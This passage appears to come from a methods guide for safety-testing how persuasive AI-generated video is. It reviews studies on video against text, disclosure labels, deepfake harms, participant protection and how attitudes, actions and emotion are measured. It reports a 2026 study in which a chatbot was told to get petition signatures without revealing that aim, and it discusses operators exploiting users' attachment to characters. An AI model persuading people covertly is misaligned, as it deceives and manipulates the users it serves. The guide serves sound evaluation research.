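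The testers have to decide how much the human-made film should share with the generated one. Having professionals film the same script isolates the effect of the generator's pictures and voices. Giving them only the brief tests the writing as well, which is closer to the choice a campaign faces. Researchers from Ipsos and Syracuse University, whose work App Developer Magazine described, started with existing 30-second advertisements from ten major brands, used Google Gemini to reconstruct the brief behind each one, and made new versions with Sora 2. They tested all 20 advertisements on 3,000 American consumers, who responded more strongly to the human-made ones. Advertisements from major brands are a demanding standard, and some viewers may already have known them.

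### What picture and sound add to the same words

The largest direct test of the script comparison predates today's generators. *The (minimal) persuasive advantage of political video over text* (Wittenberg, Tappin and colleagues, 2021) reports two experiments with 7,609 Americans and 72 human-made clips. The first used 48 professional political advertisements, and the second 24 widely watched YouTube clips about COVID-19. For each of three or four messages, participants were randomly assigned to watch the clip, read a detailed transcript that described the important images, or get nothing.

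Participants who saw a message rated whether the event in it had happened. For example, after a clip of Senator Bernie Sanders, they rated whether he had said that public colleges should be free. Everyone, including those who saw nothing, also rated their agreement with the claim. The table gives differences in standard deviations.

| Outcome | Political advertisements | COVID-19 clips |
|---|---|---|
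| Belief that the event happened, video against transcript | 0.26 | 0.28 |
| Agreement with the message, video against transcript | 0.08 | 0.11 |
| Willingness to share, video against transcript | 0.08 | 0.08 |
| Agreement with the message, transcript against nothing | 0.07 | 0.14 |

Video made people noticeably more certain than the transcript did that an event had happened, but it was only slightly more persuasive. An effect of 0.08 standard deviations is two points on a scale with a standard deviation of 25 points. The pattern held across all the clips, since video's largest advantage on agreement was smaller than its smallest advantage on belief. The statistical model pulls estimates for individual clips towards the average, so the clips may differ somewhat more than these estimates suggest.

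The word "minimal" in the title needs care, because picture and sound supplied roughly half of video's total effect, though that total was small. Adding the last row of the table to the second row gives a total of about 0.15 in the first experiment and 0.25 in the second. The transcripts were also a weak comparison, and Wittenberg and colleagues think a well-written article might have narrowed the gap further. However, participants had to look at what they were given, so the experiments couldn't measure any advantage video has in getting people's attention. David Rand, one of the researchers, told MIT News, in *Is watching believing?*, that people scrolling through a feed might stop more readily for a video than for text.

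The results for generated video are no more dramatic. *Let's Get Reel* (2026) compared four ways of presenting a foreign-policy scenario: an AI-generated video, a long text with AI-generated images, the long text alone, and a short text. The researchers could not distinguish the video's effects from those of the long text alone, and the video was marginally weaker than the text with images. They had expected the video to stir the strongest emotions and shift policy preferences the most. All three long versions outperformed the short one on every measure except attentiveness. Length mattered more than medium, which fits the finding from chatbot research that persuasion grows with the amount of information.

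Deceptive video hasn't shown a consistent advantage either. *How persuasive are political cheapfakes disseminated via social media?* (Hameleers, van der Meer and Vliegenthart, 2025) reports two experiments, with 874 and 733 people, in which misleadingly edited real footage was no more credible than false text or images. In the later experiment on MH370 and Ukraine, Hameleers and van der Meer found a credibility advantage for video on only one issue, and no difference in emotional response between the media on either. Both sets of credibility results are only indirect evidence about attitudes, since Wittenberg and colleagues found that credibility and attitudes can change by very different amounts.

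A generator also lets testers change one feature of a film and keep the rest the same, which is hard to do with a camera. In *Should Candidates Campaign Like Influencers?*, Sui (2026) used this method in two experiments on political candidates, keeping the candidate's face, voice and message the same while varying the visual style and how personally the candidate addressed viewers. Neither the informal look nor the chatty script made viewers feel closer to the candidate, and both made the candidate seem less competent. If the congestion-charge films are persuasive, the testers could use the same method to find out why, for example by keeping the presenter and changing only the music.

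### Weak generators or weak scripts?

A developer could find these results reassuring, or suspect that the researchers used poor films. Early generated video had flaws such as stiff faces, odd voices and strange hands, which distract viewers from a message about foreign policy. This might explain the result in *Let's Get Reel*, and the Ipsos and Syracuse comparison supports the idea that production quality still matters, at least in advertising.

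It can't be the whole explanation, because the clips in the 2021 experiments had no generation flaws and still beat their transcripts by only about a tenth of a standard deviation. Some evidence also suggests that generated footage can already match real footage. For one experiment, Clark and Lewandowsky filmed an actor as a vegan influencer who admits to being seen eating meat, and made an AI version with the same actor and script. Among viewers who got no warning, 83% of those who saw the real film and 88% of those who saw the AI version believed the confession because of the video. Utah Valley University's *Study Finds AI-Generated Videos Influence Voters as Effectively as Authentic Political Content* (2026) reports a similar result for voters' opinions.

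Weak scripts are harder to rule out. If the arguments are poor, neither the film nor the text will move anyone much, so there will be little difference to find. The long versions in *Let's Get Reel* did outperform the short one, so the words had some effect. But none of these experiments involved searching dozens of scripts and films for the most persuasive, as a campaign with a cheap generator could do. They show that video has a modest advantage on average, but provide much less evidence about the most persuasive film out of fifty.

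The five groups help to tell the explanations apart. If the human-made film beats the script and the generated film doesn't, the generator is limiting the effect, and the developer should expect the effect to grow with the next version. If neither film beats the script, better pictures probably won't increase the effect much. If even the script does no better than the gardening film, the testers haven't found a persuasive argument yet and should go back to elicitation before drawing any conclusion about safety.

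### What a label changes

Developers and lawmakers often propose labels as a remedy, and the EU's AI Act requires disclosure for deepfakes. For written arguments, a label that names AI as the source does very little to change how persuasive they are. Gallegos and colleagues gave 1,601 Americans the same AI-written messages, labeled as written by an expert AI model, labeled as written by a human policy expert, or unlabeled. Of those who saw a label, 92% believed it. The AI label changed the attitude shift by 0.11 points compared with no label (95% confidence interval −1.73 to 1.96).

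A result like that can also mean that a study was too small to detect a difference. *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (2026) addressed this with an equivalence test, in which researchers decide in advance how large a difference would matter and check whether the data rule it out. Support for a policy rose by 12.6 points after a chat with an unlabelled chatbot and by 13.1 points when the chatbot identified itself as AI and carried the EU label. The test ruled out any effect of the label larger than 3.7 points in either direction. Nearly 98% of participants remembered the label, so few had missed it. Telling people that the chatbot was trying to persuade them did reduce its effect.

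Labels matter more when a picture serves as evidence. Wittenberg, Epstein and colleagues (2025), in *Labeling AI-generated media online*, showed 7,579 Americans social media posts with misleading AI images that had circulated online. In the first of two experiments, the label "AI-generated" lowered belief in a post's claim by 0.14 standard deviations but barely changed people's willingness to share it. In the second, a label that identified the image as AI-generated and warned that it could mislead people lowered belief by 0.34 standard deviations.

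The best numbers for video come from Clark and Lewandowsky's study of the official in the bar, in which participants rated his guilt from −3 to +3. The average was −0.29 in the control group, 2.14 among those who saw the deepfake without a warning, and 0.62 among those told beforehand that this specific video was a deepfake. The warning removed about 63% of the video's effect. Even participants who said they believed the video was fake rated him guiltier than the control group did. The groups had only 34 to 48 people each, so the percentage is rough. The official was also fictional, and some participants may have treated the confession as part of a story rather than as evidence. *Credibility attacks do not enhance the impact of deepfake warnings* found that a warning works no better when viewers also learn something that discredits the person speaking.

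These findings are compatible if a label's effect depends on what viewers learn from it. Learning who or what wrote an argument that a charge would speed up the buses doesn't make the argument better or worse. But a confession that never took place is worthless as evidence, and a label that reveals this gives people a reason to discount it. The congestion-charge films may combine argument and false evidence, for instance by playing a narrated argument over what looks like real footage of an ambulance stuck in traffic. The testers should therefore ask separately whether viewers believe the scene happened and whether they support the charge, because a label could correct the belief and leave most of the support in place.

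The label in the test should match the one the developer or platform will use, including its size and position. If that label is a small tag in the corner, testing a bold warning on a separate page before the film would overstate how well disclosure works.

### Protecting participants

The experiment tries to change people's minds with the strongest material the testers can find, so an ethics committee has to approve it and participants have to consent. But the consent form can itself act as a label. In the bar experiment, a general notice that deepfakes exist lowered the official's guilt rating from 2.14 to 0.73, although it didn't make viewers more likely to think that this video was fake. It also lowered the rating for the real film, from 2.18 to 1.49. If the consent form for the congestion-charge study warned about AI video, it would in effect give the unlabelled group a label. The form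 can instead tell participants that they may see material meant to persuade them, that some of it may be one-sided or misleading, and that they will learn at the end where it came from. Every group should get the same form.

Technical checks should also come before random assignment. In the first of the 2021 experiments, 7,982 people consented but only 4,629 passed tests of whether they could play, see and hear a video. Removing people before assignment makes the sample less typical but keeps the groups comparable. If people are instead removed for failing a question about the film they have just watched, different kinds of people can drop out of different groups.

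The films should not show real people doing things they never did. Petrova (2026), in *Deepfake videos degrade political reputations even when viewers realize they are fake*, described a 2021 experiment with more than 3,000 adults in the United States and the Netherlands, some of whom watched faked statements by Nancy Pelosi or the Dutch politician Sybrand Buma. Viewers found the videos hard to believe but still thought less of the politicians afterwards. A point-by-point fact-check made the videos even less believable but didn't repair the reputations. *Beyond Credibility*, an experiment with 802 people, likewise found that a deepfake with low credibility left viewers with a false belief and a worse opinion of the politician in it. Researchers who use a real person's face therefore can't count on undoing the harm by explaining that the video is fake. Clark and Lewandowsky invented their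 characters and got the actors' consent. The congestion-charge films can likewise use consenting actors and an invented city, mayor and nurse.

It is harder to decide whether to correct factual errors in the films. Gallegos and colleagues corrected the mistakes in their AI-written messages by hand, which protects participants but may make the messages less persuasive. A campaign worker who wants to block the charge may be happy to use an invented figure for lost jobs. The testers could correct the films in the main experiment and treat the result as a cautious estimate. They could then estimate how much the falsehoods add by running a smaller study with uncorrected films on a subject where a false belief does no harm, such as a charge in an invented city.

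At the end of the session, the testers tell participants what the study was about, who or what made the film they saw, and which of its claims were false or disputed. This debriefing has to match the group. Clark and Lewandowsky, for example, wrote a separate version for participants they had told that a real video was fake. Anyone who watched the film opposing the charge should also see the best arguments for it, because a list of corrections can't balance a film that was accurate but one-sided.

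About a week later, the testers ask everyone the question about the charge again. If those who saw a persuasive film still differ from those who watched the gardening film, the debriefing didn't fully work, and those who saw the persuasive film should get a further correction. In the experiment with Pelosi and Buma, most of the damage had faded by the end of the week, but the statements were so out of character that viewers doubted them from the start, so the effect of a believable film about traffic might last longer.

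This follow-up protects participants, but it can't measure how long the film's effect would last outside the study, where nobody debriefs the audience. To measure that, testers would have to postpone the debriefing until after the second survey. An ethics committee might accept a week's delay for accurate films about a congestion charge, but it would have much less reason to accept one for a false film about a vaccine. Testers will therefore find it hardest to measure how long the most harmful kinds of persuasion last.

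## Measuring attitudes, behaviour and emotion

So far, the congestion-charge experiment has used one rating of support from 0 to 100. Someone who mildly favours the charge might answer 55 today and 65 tomorrow without seeing a film in between. The rating also doesn't measure whether that person would sign a petition or whether the film left them upset. The testers therefore need several measures.

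### Attitude scales

A better measure of support averages the answers to four or five questions, such as whether the charge is a good idea, whether it is fair, and whether the participant would want one in their own city. At least one question should be worded against the charge and scored in reverse, so that people who agree with everything don't count as supporters.

Averaging helps because random errors partly cancel out. *Reliability* is the share of the variation in scores that reflects real differences between people. If one question has reliability r, the average of k similar questions has

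reliability = k × r ÷ (1 + (k − 1) × r)

If answers to the questions correlate at r = 0.5, a four-question scale has a reliability of 0.8. Random error also shrinks the observed standardised effect, which equals the true effect multiplied by the square root of reliability. A true effect of 0.20 would appear as about 0.14 with one question and 0.18 with four, so a one-question study would need 60% more participants than a four-question study to detect it.

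EGAP's *10 Things to Know About Indices* explains that a combined score also avoids the problem of testing many outcomes separately, but hides the effect on each one. For example, a film might make the charge seem fairer without making anyone want it in their own city. The testers should report the average as the main result and list the results for individual questions below it. A police thriller needs separate scales for fear of crime and warmth towards the police, because combining them could hide a shift in one.

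### Rating before and after, or only after

If participants also rate the charge before the film, the testers can adjust for their earlier opinions, which account for much of the variation in their later answers. However, people may stick to an answer they have already given. The six experiments in *Increasing Precision in Survey Experiments Without Introducing Bias* showed little or no such bias. Jordan, Ollerenshaw and Trexler (2025) tested for it with 13,163 Americans in *Repeated Measure Designs are Superior for (Most) Experimental Survey Research Applications* and found that asking twice made effects about 20% smaller on average. It also made the estimates more precise, reducing the standard error (the typical chance error of an estimate) by 31% to 48% in the experiments where each person saw only one version of the material, as in a video test.

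The more accurate design depends on the size of the study and of the effect. If a film truly raises support by five points and ratings have a standard deviation of 25, asking twice underestimates the effect by about one point. With 500 people per group, the standard error is about 1.6 points for after-only ratings and 0.9 for before-and-after ratings, so asking twice is more accurate despite the bias. With 5,000 per group, the after-only standard error falls to 0.5 points, less than the one-point bias, so asking only afterwards is more accurate. For a film with a two-point effect, the bias is only 0.4 points, and asking twice is more accurate up to roughly 5,000 people per group. Short clips will probably have small effects, so most video tests should ask twice. Because the bias makes a generator look safer than it is, testers could let a random quarter of participants skip the first rating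 and compare their results with everyone else's.

Participants can't reliably report how much their views have changed. Jordan and colleagues asked people whether their views had shifted since earlier in the survey. Among those whose answers had changed, only 39% correctly reported the direction of the change, and half said their views had stayed about the same.

Showing everyone both the persuasive film and the gardening film, in random order, would also save money, but it works badly for persuasion because the effect of the first film carries over. Suppose the persuasive film raises support from 50 to 55 and the effect lasts. People who see it first answer 55 after both films. The others answer 50 after the gardening film and 55 after the persuasive one. The groups differ by five points after the first film and by zero after the second, so the average difference is 2.5 points, half the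 true effect. Liu and Zhang (2026), in *Analyzing Within-Subject Experiments*, derived the general rule that this average is wrong by half the difference in carryover between the two orders. They also warned against relying on a statistical test to detect carryover. When they added an artificial difference of 0.2 points to real data on a three-point scale, the test did not detect it.

### Implicit tests

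People may hide some attitudes, especially towards minorities. Implicit tests are meant to get around this by measuring performance instead of asking for an opinion. In the best-known one, the implicit association test, participants sort faces and words with two keys. If they are faster when White faces share a key with pleasant words than when Black faces do, their result is scored as a preference for White people.

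Psychologists disagree about how much these scores mean. Corneille and Gawronski (2024), in *Self-reports are better measurement instruments than implicit measures*, argued that asking people directly is usually better. Moreau objected that self-reports might miss subtle, momentary changes, a relevant concern for ratings taken straight after a film. In *Reply to 'Temporal stability in measurements matters only for stable constructs'* (2025), Corneille and Gawronski answered that they knew of no evidence that implicit tests capture such states better. Replication Index's *Is the Implicit Association Test Too Big To Fail?* (2025) adds that different implicit tests agree poorly with one another.

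*On the relationship between indirect measures of Black versus White racial attitudes* (2026) was a joint study of 2,114 White Americans by researchers on opposing sides of the dispute. Self-reported attitudes explained about 45% of the variation in discriminatory behaviour in laboratory tasks, and implicit tests explained about another 2.5%. The collaborators still disagreed about whether this addition was important.

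Forscher, Lai and colleagues (2019) combined 492 studies with 87,418 participants in *A Meta-Analysis of Procedures to Change Implicit Measures*. They found that many procedures shifted implicit scores, usually by less than 0.30 standard deviations, but that these shifts did not explain changes in behaviour. If a generated film changed only an implicit score, the developer would have little reason to expect viewers to act differently. A multi-item scale should therefore be the main measure, even for sensitive subjects.

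### When participants guess the purpose

Most viewers of a two-minute film praising a congestion charge can guess what the researchers are looking for, and some may adjust their answers to help. This is called a demand effect. *A meta-analysis of the impact and heterogeneity of explicit demand characteristics* combined 252 results from 52 studies that deliberately gave participants cues about the hypothesis. On average, answers moved towards the hypothesis by g = 0.21, but the results varied so much that a new study could plausibly find a shift anywhere from 0.46 away from the hypothesis to 0.89 towards it.

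Other studies are more reassuring about demand effects. In *No Evidence of Experimenter Demand Effects in Three Online Psychology Experiments*, participants who were told the hypothesis changed their beliefs about the study's purpose but not their attitudes or behaviour. In *The Effect of Experimenter Demand on Inference*, Winichakul, Lezama and colleagues (2024) applied strong cues in opposite directions to the conditions they were comparing, but could not erase or reverse an effect. De Quidt, Vesterlund and Wilson (2026) reviewed demand effects in *How Serious Are Experimenter Demand Effects?* and concluded that good design is normally enough to deal with them.

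Video tests have less room for error than most because the differences they look for can be as small as the 0.08 advantage of political advertisements over their transcripts. Demand effects distort a comparison only when they differ between the groups. They are less likely to distort the comparison between a film and its script, which reveal the researchers' interest about equally, than the comparison with the gardening film, whose viewers have no hint about which answer the researchers would prefer.

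The testers can take three precautions:

- *Hide the purpose.* The invitation can describe a study of short films and local issues, which is true but doesn't reveal the hypothesis.
- *Add distractor items.* Questions about libraries, recycling and school meals can surround the questions about the charge. They won't necessarily stop people from repeating their earlier answers: Jordan and colleagues found that putting more material between the two ratings did not reduce the bias.
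- *Ask again in a separate survey.* A few days later, participants can get a general survey about city life that doesn't mention the film. Broockman, Kalla and Sekhon (2016), in *The Design of Field Experiments With Survey Outcomes*, discuss studies that separate the message from the survey in this way, and warn that common versions are expensive and vulnerable to bias.

Debriefing has to wait until after the later survey, so this method best suits accurate films. A smaller effect in that survey wouldn't prove that demand effects caused the original result, because real persuasion also fades.

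If doubts remain, the testers can measure how much demand could matter by telling some randomly chosen participants that the researchers expect high support for the charge, and others that the researchers expect low support. The gap between the two groups' answers shows how far such hints can move the ratings. *Measuring and Bounding Experimenter Demand* (de Quidt, 2018) used this method on 11 standard tasks and found bounds averaging 0.13 standard deviations. That is about three points on a scale with a standard deviation of 25, which is modest for many experiments but larger than a short clip's likely effect.

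### Actions with a real cost

Participants can say they support the charge without giving anything up, but signing a real petition requires their name and email address, and donating part of a bonus leaves them with less money. For the congestion-charge study, the testers could offer each participant £1 to keep or give to a clean-air group, a motorists' group or an unrelated charity. The unrelated charity matters because a moving film might make people more generous generally.

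These measures have drawbacks. Few people may sign or donate, and a yes-or-no outcome contains less information than a scale. The testers also can't ask for the same signature before and after the film, though they can use attitudes measured beforehand to improve the estimate. The actions require little money or effort, so a result involving a £1 bonus may not apply to voting or vaccination.

### Changing minds and getting signatures

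The best evidence on how attitudes and actions relate comes from two experiments published in April 2026 in *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions*. British adults chatted with an AI model for about seven minutes on average. The model's task was to get them to sign one of eight real petitions, on subjects such as nuclear war, facial recognition and child poverty, without revealing this aim. A control group chatted about a neutral topic. Participants rated the petition and the organisation behind it before and after the chat, and could then sign on a separate page. The researchers counted only completed signatures.

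Study 1 had 8,000 participants and compared five models, each with three kinds of persuasive instruction: information about the petition, information about the organisation, or a prompt drawn at random from a pool of 200. Participants could donate from a bonus of between 50 pence and £4 and click a screen up to 100 times to raise more money for the organisation. They then chose whether to redirect the money raised to GiveWell, a charity evaluator.

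Study 2, with 9,950 participants, compared eight strategies, including stirring emotion, planning when and how to act, building up small commitments, imagining later regret, and giving facts about the issue. A combined strategy let the model use any of the others. Participants also chose whether 25 pence should go to the organisation, to GiveWell, or to neither.

| Result | Study 1 | Study 2 |
|---|---|---|
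| Signing the petition, AI against control | +12.8 points | +19.7 points |
| Directing charity money to the organisation | +11.3 points | +6.1 points |
| Share of bonus donated | +4.9 points | not measured |
| Clicks to raise money | +2.3 | not measured |
| Correlation between effects on support and on signing | 0.05 (15 conditions) | 0.18 (8 conditions) |
| Correlation between reported learning and effect on support | 0.87 | 0.85 |
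| Correlation between reported learning and effect on signing | −0.15 | −0.16 |

The first three rows are in percentage points. The clicking result is the weakest because it was no longer statistically significant without the child poverty petition.

The conditions that changed attitudes most differed from those that changed behaviour most. In Study 1, information about the petition raised support by 0.20 standard deviations and the random prompts raised it by 0.07, but both raised signing by about the same amount (12 and 13 percentage points). In Study 2, facts about the issue were among the most effective ways to change attitudes but the least effective way to get signatures (16.2 points). The combined strategy was the most effective at getting signatures (23.7), followed by planning (21.2) and commitments (20.6).

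The correlations alone do not prove that attitudes and actions are unrelated. With only eight conditions, a correlation of 0.18 is compatible with a true value from about −0.6 to 0.8. With 15 conditions, a correlation of 0.05 is compatible with a true value from about −0.5 to 0.5. The effects on signing were also fairly similar across strategies, which makes any relationship harder to detect. But the poor performance of issue facts on signing, and the near-zero link between learning and signing in both studies, also suggest that attitudes and actions are unrelated.

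An exploratory analysis suggests this is because the chats changed attitudes mainly among people who didn't already support the petition, and increased action mainly among those who did. Facts may persuade sceptics, while supporters who haven't yet signed need a reason to do it now.

### What a test of attitudes alone would miss

Suppose 1,000 people watch a film supporting the congestion charge, and 400 of them already support it. The film changes nobody's rating of the charge, but the share of supporters who sign a petition rises from the 10% expected without the film to 25%. That is 60 extra signatures, but a test that measured only attitudes would show no effect. The ordinary woman avatar in the environmental experiment produced a similar difference between choices and attitudes.

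An attitude-only test could also choose the wrong films. The pilot described earlier keeps the films that raise support most, and these may be full of facts that do little to make anyone act. The testers should therefore run a second search for films that get people to sign or donate, and some briefs should call for films that directly ask viewers to act. The model in the April 2026 study may have affected behaviour more than a typical film would, because it was explicitly instructed to get a signature, whereas many films make no request.

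Remedies may also affect attitudes and behaviour differently. If a developer made its generator put fewer claims in its narration, attitude scores might fall while the power to mobilise supporters stayed the same. Attitude ratings are still needed, because winning over opponents is a separate risk that petition results might not reveal.

### Measuring emotion

Emotion may explain how a film influences viewers, and some emotional effects are harmful in themselves. Testers can ask viewers what they feel or record signs of emotion from their faces and bodies.

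| Measure | What it detects | Main sources of error |
|---|---|---|
| Self-report scale | Named feelings, such as fear or hope, and their strength | Memory, embarrassment, demand effects |
| Moment-by-moment rating with a dial or slider | Which scene changed the feeling | Delayed reactions; the task distracts from the film |
| Skin conductance | Arousal, through tiny changes in sweating | Heat and movement; does not separate joy from fear |
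| Heart rate | Changes in arousal and attention | Movement, breathing, caffeine |
| Facial coding by software | Visible expressions, such as a smile or frown | Poor lighting, polite smiles, feelings that don't show |
| EEG (electrodes on the scalp) | Fast changes in brain activity linked to attention and other states | Blinks and muscle movement; the link to a particular emotion is indirect |

Self-report is the most practical measure for a study with thousands of participants, and the only one in the table that lets viewers name what they feel. A moment-by-moment rating can help locate a disturbing scene, but the testers should collect it from a separate group so that rating doesn't weaken the film's effect in the main experiment.

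Bodily measures would be worth using if they predicted what people do later. Correa, Stone and colleagues (2015), in *Characterizing donation behavior from psychophysiological indices of narrative experience*, tested this with 49 people, who wore EEG and heart sensors while a filmed storyteller told them about Mary, a night cleaner whom a powerful man assaults. In one version he goes to jail for three weeks, and in the other he becomes a hero and Mary is deported. Participants could then give up to $40 of their pay to a related charity, and 17 gave something.

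The researchers reported that bodily signals explained 88% of the variation in how much people gave. That figure is almost certainly too high. It came from a model with 19 predictors, and 19 predictors of pure noise would explain about 40% of the variation among 49 people. The 88% is adjusted for the number of predictors, but not for their selection from a larger set. Adding personality and reactions to the story to the candidate predictors gave the analysis more information, yet the figure fell to 41%. The researchers didn't test the model on new people, and they called for a larger replication.

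Across the whole story, 10 of the 12 signals, including heart rate, showed no significant difference between donors and non-donors or between the two versions. A measure based on variation in the time between heartbeats did differ between donors and non-donors, but it requires at least five minutes of recording, so it wouldn't work for a two-minute film. Donors also scored higher on an empathy questionnaire completed before the story, so their bodies may have reacted differently because of the kind of people they already were, not because the story had persuaded them. Without a group that saw no story, the experiment can't show how many would have donated anyway.

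### Why strong feelings are not persuasion

Arousal doesn't show which way a viewer's attitude has moved, or whether it has moved at all. A scene of an ambulance stuck in traffic might raise the heart rate of one viewer who now supports the congestion charge and of another who is furious at being manipulated. A loud crash would also raise both viewers' heart rates without making any argument, and a calm list of facts can change someone's mind while their pulse stays steady.

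Strong negative feelings don't reliably lead to action either. In the experiment by Correa and colleagues, the EEG classifier detected more negative emotion during the unjust version, yet only 22% of the people who watched it donated, compared with 46% for the milder version. The sample was small enough that this difference could be chance, but it doesn't support the idea that more upsetting films are more persuasive. Appeals to fear or guilt were also associated with less persuasion in Google's policy chats.

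### Distress and attachment as harms

A film that changes nobody's attitude may still give viewers nightmares. Testers should measure distress before the film, straight afterwards and about a week later, and ask about sleep and unwanted memories as well as mood. Many viewers want to feel briefly sad after a tragic film. Distress that lasts, or disrupts someone's sleep or work, is a harm even if the film was accurate and the viewer chose to watch it. An ethics committee may exclude people with a history of trauma for their safety, and the study will then probably underestimate the harm to the public.

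Attachment to a character needs its own questions, particularly when the character can reply to the user. Fondness for a fictional person is common and usually harmless, but it becomes a problem when the user loses sleep, withdraws from friends or pays more than they intended to keep the character. An operator could then exploit the attachment by raising the price or threatening to remove the character.

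A single session can't show whether this happens. The testers could give volunteers access to a talking character for several weeks and give a control group an equally entertaining product without one. They would record how often the volunteers return to the character, whether they turn down money to take a break from it, and how they feel after access ends. The testers should also ask both groups about loneliness and time spent with friends before and after the trial, because heavy use doesn't by itself show harm. Someone who talks to a character every evening may be neglecting friends or may have had nobody else to talk to.

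## Measuring absorption in a story

Testers can measure transportation, the viewer's absorption in a film's story, as well as the emotions the film stirs. Many researchers think transportation is the main reason stories persuade. If they are right, a short questionnaire about it could help the congestion-charge testers explain why a film about a nurse driving to a night shift changes minds. But the evidence doesn't support using the questionnaire as a quick substitute for measuring attitudes.

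### How absorption might change beliefs

The theory comes from Green and Brock's *The Role of Transportation in the Persuasiveness of Public Narratives* (2000). They borrowed the idea from the psychologist Richard Gerrig, who compared a reader to a traveller who leaves home, loses touch with parts of it, and returns somewhat changed. In their version, a reader whose attention, imagery and feelings are all focused on the story becomes less aware of the room and of facts that contradict the story.

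Green and Brock suggested several ways this could change beliefs. Disbelieving a claim takes effort, and someone absorbed in a story has little wish to argue with it. Vivid imagery may make the events feel like personal experience, which can shape attitudes strongly. Readers may also grow fond of a character and give more weight to that character's beliefs and experiences. A viewer anxious about the nurse's rent may not ask how many nurses drive to work, or whether the charge applies at night.

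Earlier theories of persuasion focused on how carefully people weigh arguments against what they already know. Transportation would work differently, because it draws attention away from the reader's own knowledge and opinions. It could therefore help a film persuade people even if the film makes hardly any factual claims, whereas the chatbots in the expert contests were more persuasive when they made more claims.

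### The first experiments

Green and Brock's main story, "Murder at the Mall", describes a psychiatric patient stabbing a little girl to death in a shopping centre. It implies, without arguing, that shopping centres are dangerous and that such patients need supervision. In the first experiment, 97 students read it, answered questions about their beliefs, and then completed a transportation questionnaire.

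The researchers compared students who scored above and below the median transportation score. The more absorbed half thought stabbings were more common, by about 0.4 standard deviations, and rated the murdered girl more favourably. They also favoured tighter restrictions on psychiatric patients, though that difference could have been chance (p = 0.07). In each of the first three experiments, the more absorbed readers held beliefs closer to the story's on all four measures, but many of the differences were too small to be conclusive.

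Half the students in the first experiment read a version that looked like a newspaper report, and half read one labelled as fiction. The label had no detectable effect on how absorbed they were or on their beliefs overall, though an experiment this small could have missed a modest effect. Labelling a generated drama as fiction may therefore not stop it from influencing viewers.

The evidence that absorbed readers argue back less was indirect. In the second experiment, with 69 people, the more absorbed readers found fewer "false notes" in the story. In the first, the researchers asked students to list their thoughts while reading, but the students wrote reactions such as "Horrifying", which didn't count for or against any belief.

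Everyone in the first experiment read the murder story, so the comparison can't show how far it changed anyone's beliefs.

### The scale and its short form

The original questionnaire has 15 statements, which participants rate from 1 (not at all) to 7 (very much). Eleven suit any story, and four ask how vividly the participant pictured particular characters. For three statements, such as one about the participant's mind wandering, a higher rating indicates less absorption, so testers subtract those ratings from 8 before adding up the total. Totals range from 15 to 105.

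In a sample of 274 students, the scale had a reliability of 0.76, estimated from how consistently people answered its statements. Scores also differed between stories. Green and Brock rewrote the murder scene so that a clown blowing bubbles gave the girl a fit of giggles. Among 38 students, the average score was 62 for this version and 74 for the original.

Markus Appel, Green and two colleagues later cut the scale to six statements. Six typical statements from a 15-statement scale with a reliability of 0.76 would have a reliability of 0.56, according to the Spearman-Brown formula. Isberner, Richter and colleagues (2018), in *Empowering Stories*, describe the short form as comparable in reliability to the original, so its six statements must correlate more strongly with each other than six typical ones would.

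The short form also leaves out two statements that would cause problems in a persuasion test. One is that the events are relevant to the participant's everyday life, and the other is that they have changed it. A driver who already resents the charge would probably agree with the first, and agreeing with the second is close to saying that the film was persuasive. Including them would make the scale correlate with attitudes partly because of how it is worded.

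The online reference entry *transportation theory psychology* (doc.surf) lists six questions in the short form: two cognitive, one general, one emotional and two about imagery. The table paraphrases them for the film about the nurse.

| Part | Statement for the congestion-charge film |
|---|---|
| Cognitive | I could imagine being there as the events happened |
| Cognitive | My mind was on the story while I watched |
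| General | I wanted to find out what happened in the end |
| Emotional | The film stirred my feelings |
| Imagery | I had a clear picture of the nurse in my mind |
| Imagery | I had a clear picture of her manager in my mind |

Isberner and colleagues adapted the short form to film in much this way, replacing references to reading and inserting the characters' names. They averaged the answers, so the result stays on the 1 to 7 scale. The five-question Video Transportation Scale by Williams and colleagues also removes references to written text, according to the same reference entry.

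Even with new wording, scores from a film and a script aren't fully comparable. Someone who watched the nurse on screen will easily report a clear picture of her, while someone who read the script had to imagine her. In an experiment by Isberner and colleagues, 77 people watched or read excerpts from three Disney stories. Those who usually form weak mental images were more absorbed by the films (5.3 on the 7-point scale) than by the texts (4.2). Those who form vivid images averaged 5.1 for the films and 5.6 for the texts, a difference that could have been due to chance. Testers comparing a film with its script should therefore also report the score without the two imagery statements.

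### How far stories change attitudes

Experiments with control groups can measure a story's effect without measuring transportation. *The persuasive effects of narrative entertainment* (Rahmani, Montano and colleagues, 2025) combined 377 results from 77 experimental comparisons of radio, television and film stories, with 24,380 participants. Its search for studies ended in 2020, before today's video generators existed. Every row of the table except the last compares a story with no message or an unrelated message, using 63 of the 77 comparisons.

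| Results included | Standardised effect | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| All outcomes | 0.236 | 0.139 to 0.332 |
| Attitudes | 0.276 | 0.149 to 0.404 |
| Behaviour | 0.210 | 0.008 to 0.411 |
| Laboratory experiments | 0.322 | 0.188 to 0.455 |
| Online experiments | 0.276 | −0.018 to 0.570 |
| Field experiments | 0.112 | −0.080 to 0.303 |
| Measured immediately | 0.268 | 0.168 to 0.368 |
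| Measured after more than a day | 0.199 | 0.033 to 0.364 |
| Story against non-narrative message | 0.231 | −0.133 to 0.595 |

An attitude effect of 0.276 is about seven points on a scale with a standard deviation of 25. The field estimate is about a third of the laboratory estimate, which matters for any forecast of effects outside a study.

Rahmani and colleagues point out that the effects almost always declined when researchers followed the same people over time. The small difference between immediate and delayed results doesn't show that the effects hardly fade, because the two rows come largely from different studies, and online experiments almost never measured later effects.

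Stories made mainly to entertain had about the same average effect (0.241) as stories made to educate or persuade (0.233), which is relevant to the police thriller that nobody designed to change attitudes. However, when the expected direction of an effect was unclear, Rahmani and colleagues recorded its size and ignored its sign. This raises the average because chance differences no longer cancel out. With 90 people in each group, a film with no effect would appear, on average, to have an effect of about 0.12. The problem is more likely to affect ordinary entertainment, where researchers often have less reason to expect a particular direction.

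It is less certain whether stories persuade better than other messages. The last row of the table rests on 14 comparisons, and its interval includes both no advantage and a very large one. *Long-term Persuasive Effects in Narrative Communication Research* (Oschatz and Marker, 2020) combined 14 studies that measured effects both immediately and later, and obtained a more precise estimate. Stories beat non-narrative messages by 0.14 standard deviations immediately and by 0.16 after an average delay of about two months. Both intervals excluded zero. All but two of the studies dealt with health, and some used printed stories, so the result may not hold for political films.

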